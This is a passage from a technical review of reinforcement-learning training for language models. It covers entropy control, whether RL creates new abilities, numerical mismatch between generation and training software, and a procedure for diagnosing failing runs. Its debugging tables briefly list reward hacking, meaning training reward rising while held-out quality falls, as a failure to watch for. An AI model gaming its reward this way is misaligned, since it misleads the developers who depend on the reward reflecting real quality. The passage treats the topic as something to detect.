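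Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most versions now reached similar ceilings. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly reduced $B$, from 2.01 to 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ stayed the same, reaching 90% of the total gain would take about 16% more compute. ScaleRL also uses higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, which helps losses like DAPO's most. Rounding errors may therefore explain part of DAPO's low ceiling in the basic recipe. CISPO's remaining advantage is that its results depend less on the exact clipping limit.

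Scale mattered more than most of these details. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance eventually plateaued. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out training problems were still rising. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. With the total batch size fixed, sampling 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per prompt made almost no difference. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000.

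Reusing rollouts may not be necessary. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) included RLOO in its comparison. RLOO is a plain policy gradient that uses the average reward of the other answers as its baseline. It takes one step per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping is unnecessary. With numerical errors reduced, RLOO gave the best results in the study. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones in AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps.

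Strictly on-policy training is slower because generation has to wait for each update. Khatri's team got the best efficiency by letting the training software run up to eight updates ahead of the software that generates text. Strictly on-policy training is simpler for a small run, but in a large run the time saved by relaxing it can outweigh the damage from stale rollouts. For those large runs, the evidence for CISPO or GSPO is stronger than for GRPO's original clipping.

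### Why entropy collapses

Entropy usually falls during policy-gradient training, and Petrenko and colleagues derive an approximation for its change at one point in the text:

$$\Delta H \propto -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\, A(a)\, L(a)\, \pi(a) \,\right]$$

$A(a)$ is the advantage of token $a$, and $L(a)$ is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy falls when likely tokens also have high advantages. The earlier policy gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2. If A is right, the average in brackets is +0.071 and entropy falls. If B is right, the average is −0.071 and entropy rises.

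A well-pretrained model usually resembles the first case, since it already gives right answers more probability than wrong ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that rollouts with positive advantages always had higher likelihoods during training than those with negative ones. This explains why GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages average zero. The process also reinforces itself, because favoured solutions appear more often in the next batch.

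Reusing rollouts speeds up the loss of entropy. In Petrenko's experiments, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO lost considerably less. Low entropy also made models harder to train further. After training on mathematics with GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter model learned AppWorld tasks poorly, and it learned mathematics poorly when trained on AppWorld first. Models that had kept their entropy could still learn the second task.

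Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between a model's entropy $H$ and its score $R$ on test problems:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The score reaches its maximum, $b - a$, at zero entropy. If entropy starts at 0.5, the model has made 84% of its possible gain by the time entropy falls to 0.1. On this view, the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when no entropy is left.

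The relation describes runs that do nothing to preserve entropy, so it is not a fixed limit. Li and colleagues argue that accuracy can rise while entropy stays steady if the developer controls which rollouts contribute to the update.

### Controlling entropy during a run

The traditional remedy adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective. Petrenko and colleagues point out that a fixed multiple cannot adapt as the run changes, and that computing the exact entropy takes a lot of memory because it needs the logits for the whole vocabulary.

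Their own method, REPO, changes the advantage instead:

$$A'(a) = A(a) - \beta\, L(a)$$

Unlikely tokens get a bonus and likely ones a deduction. One version makes β proportional to the size of the advantage and adjusts the strength after every batch, doubling it when entropy is below its starting level and halving it when entropy is above that level. A second method, ADAPO, moves DAPO's upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32 in the same way. The first scored higher than GRPO, which it modifies, and ADAPO scored higher than DAPO.

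Entrocraft, the method of Li and colleagues, controls entropy by filtering the rollouts, without changing the loss. If entropy is below a target range, it drops rollouts with positive advantages, so the update only lowers the probability of wrong answers. If entropy is above the range, it drops rollouts with negative advantages. The developer can then schedule entropy over the whole run, much like a learning rate.

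A constant target of 0.5 worked at first but became unstable after 200,000 training samples. By then most answers were right, and the updates meant to raise entropy depended on a few wrong ones. Lowering the target steadily from about 0.6 to between 0.1 and 0.2 avoided the problem. The team compared methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using average accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition:

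| Method | After 100,000 samples | After 400,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| Entrocraft | 13.1% | 16.2% |

Too much entropy can be as harmful as too little. Clip-Cov, a method from Cui's team, removes some of the tokens responsible for the largest drops in entropy. With this method, the model's entropy eventually grew too large, and its score on the easier MATH-500 problems fell from 79.7% to 77.5% in the last quarter of the run.

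The evidence that Entrocraft keeps outputs varied is weaker. The paper's abstract reports a 50% gain in success over many attempts, but its main results show the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rising from 40.0% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems in a 30-problem competition. Entrocraft raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 6.3 points when combined with GRPO and by 2.4 points when combined with GSPO.

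The best schedule is also unsettled. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) proposes three others, including one that raises entropy before lowering it and one that makes it oscillate. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy over the whole run predicted test accuracy better than entropy at the end. A developer should therefore monitor entropy from the first steps, because a late correction may not make up for exploration the policy missed earlier.

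### New abilities or concentrated old ones

If training mostly concentrates probability, it may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

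Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models. The trained models did better than the base model when given one attempt and worse when given many. Lambert's RLHF Book similarly describes all training after pretraining as elicitation, meaning that it brings out potential set mostly by the base model. The book's example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the stages after pretraining. Liu and colleagues, who developed Dr. GRPO, also found that DeepSeek-R1's base model wrote "Aha" and "wait" and checked its own work before any reinforcement learning.

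The opposing evidence comes mainly from longer training runs. According to Khatri and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the ProRL project (2025) trained for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Critics of the concentration view can also argue that short runs with collapsing entropy are a poor test of what reinforcement learning can achieve.

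Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, accuracy on one attempt rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

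The team also sorted the Qwen model's solutions by their main strategy, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search.

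The base model may already use these strategies, but rarely. If it uses one 2% of the time, a sample of 16 answers will miss it 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can raise pass@k just by making rare but valid strategies more common, and can lower it by suppressing strategies that the training problems did not reward. Their theory shows that concentration is enough to explain both results, but because it assumes a fixed set of strategies, it can't settle whether longer training creates new ones.

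Part of the dispute depends on where to draw the line between a rare ability and a missing one. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a pass@1024 test has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a correct solution. Training that raises the success rate to 50% only makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, but to anyone using the model the ability is new. Many rounds of training can do this even though a single round almost never samples the final solution, because each round can reinforce a partial improvement that makes the next one more likely.

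## Removing numerical causes of collapse

Training can build up a rare ability over many rounds only if the run stays stable. But long runs often collapse, meaning that the reward falls over a few hundred steps, sometimes to almost nothing. One cause, unrelated to the reward, is that the program that generates the rollouts and the program that trains on them compute different probabilities for the same text and weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch, where "inference" means generation.

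### Two programs, one set of weights

Developers generate rollouts with a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both follow the same formulas, but computers round the result of every operation, so the two programs can get different answers if they order the operations differently. In BF16, the most common 16-bit number format for training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 and then adding 0.003 again gives 1, because each sum rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

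The generation program writes tokens one at a time, while the training program processes the whole text in parallel, so the two add numbers in different orders. They also use different kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. In some kernels, the order of addition depends on the number of texts in a batch, so even the same program can give different results for the same text.

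*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The generation program produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the training program's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a new line. Most differences between the two programs are far smaller, but the largest log-probability difference in a batch could approach 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

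A mismatch makes training off-policy even if the weights have not changed, because the rollouts come from a slightly different policy. Suppose that in the earlier two-answer example the training program gives B a probability of 0.20, the generation program gives it 0.21, and both answers earn a reward of 1. Since the rewards are equal, training should change nothing. But each draw of B pushes B's logit up by 0.8 and each draw of A pushes it down by 0.2, so the average push is 0.21 × 0.8 − 0.79 × 0.2, or 0.01, only because the generation program draws B too often. Multiplying each push by the answer's importance ratio, 0.20/0.21 for B and 0.80/0.79 for A, brings the average back to zero.

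### Separating mismatch from staleness and routing

Rollouts also become off-policy through staleness, the change in the weights since generation. Staleness arises from making several updates on one batch and from asynchronous systems, where the weights can change partway through an answer, so different versions of the policy write different parts of it.

Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the probability that the generation program gave a token, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the training program computes with the same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ the training program's probability after further updates. The importance ratio then splits into two factors:

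$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

If the inference engine assigns a token a probability of 0.10, the training engine assigns it 0.12 with the same weights, and the training engine assigns it 0.15 after further updates, then mismatch contributes a factor of 1.2 and staleness a factor of 1.25, for a total of 1.5. Clipping in PPO and GRPO usually acts only on the staleness factor. A run with one update per batch has no staleness but can still have a large mismatch.

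In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can change which expert the router picks when two have almost equal scores, and the token then passes through different weights. As the GSPO experiments showed, updates can also change the choice, so routing makes both factors larger.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the training and inference programs chose different experts in a 24-layer Qwen1.5 model. The two programs chose the same experts at every layer for only 8% of the sampled tokens. The standard deviation of the differences in log-probability was 0.24 where all the choices agreed and 0.46 where at least seven layers disagreed. In an ordinary dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, it was 0.08. Routing therefore amplifies the mismatch, but disagreement at the current token cannot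 explain all of it, because the standard deviation was well above the dense model's even where all the choices agreed. Different choices earlier in the text may account for some of the rest.

### How small errors grow with length

The importance ratio of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so the logarithms of those ratios add up. If the training program's log-probability is 0.001 higher than the generation program's at every token, the gap over 10,000 tokens is 10, and the ratio for the whole answer is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

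Independent errors partly cancel. If they average zero and have a typical size of 0.01, the sum of 10,000 of them has a typical size of 0.01 × √10,000, or 1, which changes the sequence ratio by a factor of about $e$, or 2.7. In a long answer, a steady error can therefore distort the ratio far more than random errors ten times its size.

Sequence ratios average 1 over the texts the generation program produces, so if most are far below 1, a few rare answers must have very large ratios. An estimate from a few hundred rollouts then depends mainly on whether the batch happens to contain one of those answers.

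*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the mismatch widens as answers get longer. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the resulting gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. When answers grow from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, this upper bound rises ninefold, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

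### When token ratios can replace the sequence ratio

An exact correction multiplies the gradient of every token by the ratio of the whole answer, which is too variable to use. Most algorithms multiply each token's gradient by that token's own ratio instead. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show when this substitution is justified. They write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small, and multiply out the product for an answer of $T$ tokens:

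$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i \delta_j + \dots$$

The first-order approximation keeps only $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$. The derivative of $\delta_t$ is $(1+\delta_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$, so the gradient of the approximate objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\, r(x,y) \sum_t (1+\delta_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

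This is the ordinary policy gradient with a token-level importance ratio. It points in nearly the right direction as long as the products of the $\delta$ terms are negligible. If $\delta$ is 0.001 for every token, the approximation weights each token by 1.001 regardless of the answer's length, while the exact weight is 1.105 in an answer of 100 tokens and about 22,000 in an answer of 10,000 tokens. A few tokens with ratios far from 1 can also make the approximation fail, even in a short answer.

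Zheng's team tested the argument on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model and 4,096 mathematics problems. They deliberately made the mismatch large by generating text in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and training in BF16. With one update per batch, the policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the ratios, the run soon collapsed and its entropy dropped sharply. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, which also departs from the approximation, kept the run stable but lowered its score. With several updates per batch, the most stable runs combined the ratios with clipping and a fixed choice of experts.

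These results fit the theory but do not show how accurate the approximation has to be. The experiments allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and at that length even a small, steady gap can make the neglected terms large. A run may therefore stay stable with a fairly inaccurate gradient, and the theory does not give the length or gap at which collapse begins.

### Collapse from mismatch alone

Collapse can have many causes, including a bad learning rate or a faulty reward. To isolate the mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a generation program that matches the training program to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training program, and the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The paper compares runs that use vLLM with otherwise identical runs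 that use VeXact. Each run makes one update per batch, which rules out staleness.

With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. This experiment is the strongest evidence that small numerical disagreements can cause collapse, because only the generation program was changed.

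Developers using GRPO can get the old probability in its ratio in two ways, and neither prevented collapse. The training program can recompute it, which leaves the mismatch out of the ratio. With this option, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, and to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. Developers can instead use the probability that the generation program recorded. The ratio then includes the mismatch, but the gradient still comes from the training program. The reward fell to about 0.4 with this option, but stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. Runs with other random seeds and a Llama model supported the same conclusion.

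### Why the mismatch grows during training

Rounding rules stay the same throughout a run, yet the mismatch often grows. Zhang and colleagues attribute this growth to noise in the gradient. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch began to rise. Its gradient also grew, although gradients should shrink as a model learns its training problems. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low, which suggests that the mismatch is not only fixed rounding noise.

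Their explanation uses a standard bound on the progress made in one step. Lowering the learning rate reduces the expected gain in proportion to the rate, but reduces the damage from noise in proportion to the rate squared. If a step gains 2 units and noise removes 2, halving the learning rate changes these to 1 and 0.5, so the step makes progress again. Zhang's team suspect that noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects, but they have not shown this directly.

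A low learning rate from the start would waste the early, stable part of the run, so the team looked for a signal to start lowering it. In both models, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The team multiplied the number of steps before this surge by about 1.8 and halved the learning rate at that interval until it reached a tenth of its starting value. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept the run stable, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from just two models of the same family, so other projects should treat it as a starting point for tuning.

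Dong and colleagues trace the growth in mismatch to systematic errors in the weights that the loss gives to tokens. They used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and GSPO, which had shown no unusual growth, and multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1. A factor of 1.2 was enough to make the mismatch grow, and factors of 2 and 3 made it grow faster. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made it grow. Random weights that averaged 1 and were unrelated to the tokens did not, which suggests that bias in the weights matters more than their variance.

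The mismatch creates such a bias because the two programs disagree most about unlikely tokens. It can therefore make itself worse, which would explain why returning to an earlier checkpoint often fails to prevent another collapse. Correcting the loss with importance ratios slowed the mismatch's growth in these experiments. The mismatch also grew much more slowly in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, where the spread of the token ratios rose from 0.0106 to 0.0108, than in the mixture-of-experts model, where it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 over the same number of steps. The two models used different training data, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

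### Improving the wrong policy

Importance ratios correct the gradient of the training program's policy, but users receive text from the generation program. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that an update can improve the first and harm the second. If $J$ is the expected reward, $\mu$ the generation program's policy and $\pi$ the training program's, then the change that matters from step $k$ to step $k+1$ is

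$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = \big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k)\big] + \big[J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})\big].$$

Suppose the generation program's policy solves 60% of problems before the update. After the update, the training program's policy would solve 63%, but the generation program's policy, using the same new weights, solves only 59%. The first bracket is then +3 points and the second −4, so the update makes the generation program's policy 1 point worse. The VeXact experiments found something similar for single tokens. In the first ten steps of one ordinary run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, whereas none did with VeXact.

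Liang's team therefore test each update after copying the new weights to the generation program. They generate answers to validation problems, estimate the second bracket, and restore the previous weights if the estimate is too negative. With FP8 generation, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this method and a token-level correction averaged 66.7 on five mathematics tests, compared with 64.4 for GRPO. Its training stayed stable, while runs with GRPO, masking and learning-rate decay ended in a collapse or a sharp decline.

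Rejecting updates might stabilise a run simply because the weights change less often, so the team also tested rejecting updates at random. The run with random rejection discarded 67.0% of its updates and still collapsed, while the run that used the estimate discarded 53.5% and did not. The estimate therefore contains useful information, although it does not guarantee that every accepted update is an improvement.

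### Where the diagnoses conflict

The explanations are partly compatible. Rounding could create the initial mismatch, biased updates could enlarge it, and a high learning rate could speed up the process. The disagreement is about which of these has to change to prevent collapse.

If the gradient-noise account is right, a run could collapse even without a mismatch. This could be tested by using VeXact with the models and data Zhang's team used. If the gradient still grew and the reward still collapsed, the mismatch would be mainly a symptom. If the run stayed stable, the lower learning rate probably works by limiting the mismatch. Dong's finding that unbiased random weights do no harm counts against a pure noise explanation, but it comes from a mixture-of-experts model. Repeating that test on Zhang's dense models would make the comparison fairer.

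Results for FP16 conflict more directly. FP16 is the same size as BF16 but uses more of its bits for precision and fewer for range, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.001. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 reduced the mismatch over whole answers about 24-fold. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a good algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training framework, and then collapsed. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance ratios reached 99%. FP16 also helped a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

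Zhang's 4-billion-parameter run, however, collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16. Yu and colleagues found that FP16 raised average accuracy by less than 0.3 points in each of three mixture-of-experts models. Their uncorrected runs finished with higher accuracy than the starting models, so these results are weak evidence on whether FP16 prevents collapse. Running Zhang's and Qi's recipes in one framework, and recording the mismatch in both number formats, would show whether FP16 had failed to remove the mismatch or the run had collapsed for another reason.

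Clipping needs a similar test. Zheng's runs with several updates per batch collapsed early without clipping, while Dong's team found that stronger token clipping made the mismatch grow faster. Zheng's team also used importance ratios and a fixed choice of experts, which may have offset any harm from clipping. Varying the clipping limit with and without these corrections would show whether they offset it.

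### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched kernels | Slower generation and specialised software | Runs with VeXact stayed stable | Mostly mathematics tasks |
| FP16 | Risk of numbers outside its range | Qi and colleagues: stable across several models | Zhang and colleagues: the run still collapsed |
| Routing replay | Recording and reusing expert choices | Zheng and colleagues: needed with several updates per batch | The same team: no gain with one update |
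| Truncating token ratios | One more pass through the model | Zhang and colleagues: prevented collapse | Qi and colleagues: only delayed it |
| Masking | The same pass, plus discarded data | Qi and colleagues: stable when applied to whole answers | Liang and colleagues: unstable with FP8 generation |
| Learning-rate decay | Slower learning and a schedule to tune | Zhang and colleagues: stable in two models | Liang and colleagues: unstable with FP8 generation |

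Matched kernels remove the cause of the mismatch. They also ensure that the policy being trained is the one that generates the text, which importance ratios cannot do. Their main drawback is speed, because a fixed order of addition rules out some optimisations. Newer kernels, including those DeepSeek developed for its V4 model, reduce this slowdown. Raising precision in the generation program alone is a poor substitute. Qi's team stabilised BF16 training by generating in FP32, a 32-bit format, but generation took nearly three times as long.

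FP16 needs only a small software change and runs at the same speed as BF16. Its largest number is about 66,000, so values in very large models may exceed its range. Very small gradients can also round to zero. To counter this, loss scaling, a standard feature of training software, multiplies the loss by a large number before computing gradients and divides the gradients by it afterwards.

Routing replay, the workaround that GRPO needed in the GSPO experiments, has two versions. R2 reuses the expert choices that the training program made before the updates. R3 reuses the choices the generation program made, so it reduces the mismatch as well as staleness. In Zheng's experiments, R2 worked better with two updates per batch and R3 with four or eight. The drawback of replay is that it trains the policy with experts that the router might no longer choose. Only R2 avoids this, and only for the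 first update in each batch. With one update per batch, R3 lowered the mismatch but did not improve the results.

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by its mismatch ratio but caps the ratio, often at 2 or 3. Masking gives zero weight to tokens or answers whose ratios are too extreme. Both methods require the training program to recompute the old probabilities, which Qi's team estimates takes about 25% of the training compute. Runs that already recompute them for GRPO's own ratio need only an extra multiplication, which takes little compute.

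The results of these corrections vary between projects. In Qi's BF16 tests, truncating token ratios delayed collapse, while masking whole answers prevented it but slowed learning. In Zhang's tests, truncation was the only correction that prevented collapse. Qi's team made four updates per batch and Zhang's made one, so staleness may explain part of the difference. In the VeXact experiments, truncating token ratios and also rejecting whole answers came closest to the run without mismatch.

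A fixed cap also treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose the two programs' log-odds for a token differ by 2. If the training program gives the token a probability of 0.99, the ratio is 1.06, but at a probability of 0.2 it is 6.1. A cap of 2 leaves the first ratio alone and cuts the second by two-thirds. Yu's team propose a cap that depends on the training program's probability $p$:

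$$\text{cap} = 1 + \lambda(1 - p)$$

With λ set to 2.3, the caps are 1.02 and 2.84, so the same disagreement in log-odds triggers the cap in both cases. The method raised the Qwen1.5 model's average accuracy to 34.8%, compared with 31.0% without correction and 31.4% with a fixed cap of 2. IcePop, which masks tokens with extreme ratios, reached 34.2%. The method caps only large ratios. When the team also raised small ones, accuracy fell to 6.0%, below the 28.9% before training.

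For a dense model, FP16 is a sensible first choice because it is easy to test. For a mixture-of-experts run with several updates per batch, the evidence better supports routing replay combined with truncated ratios and clipping. If the mismatch still grows, the learning rate can be lowered without changing the software, and a short run with matched kernels can show whether numerical differences are responsible. FP8 generation saves compute but increases the mismatch, so the saving has to outweigh the overhead of these corrections and the risk of losing the run.

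## Diagnosing a failing run

A rounding error, a faulty reward and a high learning rate can all produce the same falling reward curve. By the time the reward drops, the policy has often been training on its own bad text for a while, so the developer needs records from before the drop. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide that draws on training runs using one or a few GPUs, reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly deteriorates.

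### What to log

| Quantity | How to record it | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and its parts | Mean and spread of each term, before weighting | One term rising at the expense of another |
| Held-out quality | A score that plays no part in the reward, on fixed prompts with fixed sampling settings | Reward hacking and overoptimisation |
| Entropy | Average per token | Loss of variety, or growing randomness |
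| KL divergence from the reference | Per token and per answer | Sudden or steady drift |
| Gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) | Before any clipping | Noisy updates, or none |
| Response length | Median, and the share cut off at the limit | Padding and truncation |
| Mismatch | Standard deviation of the ratio between the two programs' token probabilities | Numerical trouble |
| Prompts with no signal | Share of groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward | Wasted batches |
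| Format errors | Separately in training and evaluation | Differences in how the software builds prompts |
| Sampled texts | High-scoring, low-scoring and random rollouts | Anything the numbers miss |

The choice of texts in the last row comes from walkinglabs' *Appendix A*, a debugging guide in an open course. The mean of a verifier's 0-or-1 reward is worth plotting in GRPO because it is the pass rate. *The post-training instrument cluster* argues that absolute reward values are meaningless in GRPO because the algorithm normalises them within each group, which is true of the update but not of this mean.

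The held-out set must be large enough to show a decline. Verma compared models on 36 samples and found that their ranking changed when the test set grew to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500.

Published alarm levels differ. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, while *Training Stability & Debugging*, the unsigned documentation of a training library, lists 0.05 to 0.5 as healthy. The right level also depends on the algorithm. In the mixture-of-experts experiments by Dong and colleagues, clipping affected 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens under GRPO-style rules and 8% to 15% under GSPO, yet the GSPO run was more stable. Developers should therefore base alarm levels on a healthy run of the same recipe and set them before training starts.

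### A working procedure

1. Pause the run and save the recent checkpoints, the optimiser's state and the rollouts. Then date the failure. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) counts a collapse at step $t$ if the reward drops below half its value at $t$ within 50 steps and stays there for at least ten. A reward of 0.6 at step 200 would have to fall below 0.3 by step 250. The rule works only for rewards that cannot be negative.

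2. Read the sampled texts from before and after that step.

3. Pass known good and bad texts through the complete reward code, as Amazon's *Monitoring RFT training* advises. Ten clear pairs are enough to expose a gross error, since a random scorer would rank all ten correctly only once in 1,024 tries.

4. Score the saved checkpoints on the held-out measure, to see whether quality fell before the reward did, at the same time, or not at all.

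5. Take one stored batch, compute its token probabilities in both programs, and print the tokens that enter the loss. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* warns that the hardest bugs are silent ones, such as a mask that selects the wrong tokens, an out-of-date cache or arrays of the wrong shape.

6. Restart from a checkpoint that predates the first warning. Run it once unchanged with a new random seed and once with a single change. If both runs survive, the change has not yet proved useful.

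Changing one part at a time is harder when label collection, reward model retraining and policy training are interleaved, as they were in Ziegler and colleagues' system. A bug in any part broke the whole system, and they could often find it only by running one part alone. They recommended collecting labels in large batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

The table below pairs common patterns with likely causes. Several rows draw on Verma's catalogue of failures.

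| Pattern | Likely cause | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at its minimum from the start | A scoring rule rejects everything, or the task is too hard | Score a known correct answer, then sample 64 answers per prompt |
| Rewards within each group become equal, but the texts still differ | Prompts are too easy or too hard | Count the groups that are all right or all wrong |
| Entropy slides and the texts within a group become nearly identical | Entropy collapse | Rerun briefly with a higher upper clipping limit |
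| Entropy and gradient norm rise together | Noisy or biased updates, perhaps from mismatch | Compare the two programs on a stored batch, then rerun at half the learning rate |
| Training reward rises while held-out quality falls | Reward hacking or overoptimisation | Have people compare top-scoring and random rollouts blind |
| Answers lengthen while accuracy stays flat | The reward favours length, or the loss divides by it | Correlate reward with length within groups, then check how the loss averages tokens |
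| Format errors appear in evaluation but not in training | The two use different prompt templates | Compare the exact tokens of one prompt |
| The policy recites search results or tool output | The loss includes text the policy did not write | Print the tokens that enter the loss |
| Gradient norm explodes at the first step | A wrong setting or corrupt data | Repeat one step on a stored batch with the published settings |
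| Every curve looks healthy but the text is bad | The reward has the wrong sign or target | Score the known good and bad pairs |

These causes are starting points. Verma, for example, attributes an immediate numerical failure in GSPO to the use of GRPO's much wider clipping range. But clipping has no effect at the first gradient step if the training program computes both probabilities in the ratio, so a failure at that step must have another cause.

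Entropy can rise or fall before a collapse. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, it rose sharply as the reward began to fall, across the models and datasets tested. Suppressing the tokens that most increased entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that most reduced it made the collapse happen earlier. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that entropy and gradient norm both rose in a collapsing run and both fell in a stable one. It recommends treating a joint rise as a warning, but adds that no single curve reliably predicts final performance.

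KL divergence is also easy to misread. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a healthy 7-billion-parameter run without a KL penalty, in which the divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs. Divergence can also fall after a run has failed, as it did in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a 30-billion-parameter model in five successive rounds. In the last round, one oversized update at step 20 left all four rollouts for a prompt nearly identical. The gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the policy learned nothing more from the reward. The KL penalty then pulled the measured divergence down from 0.74 to 0.055, the lowest final value of the five rounds, which would have looked like a recovery to someone watching only that curve.

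### Gwern's music run

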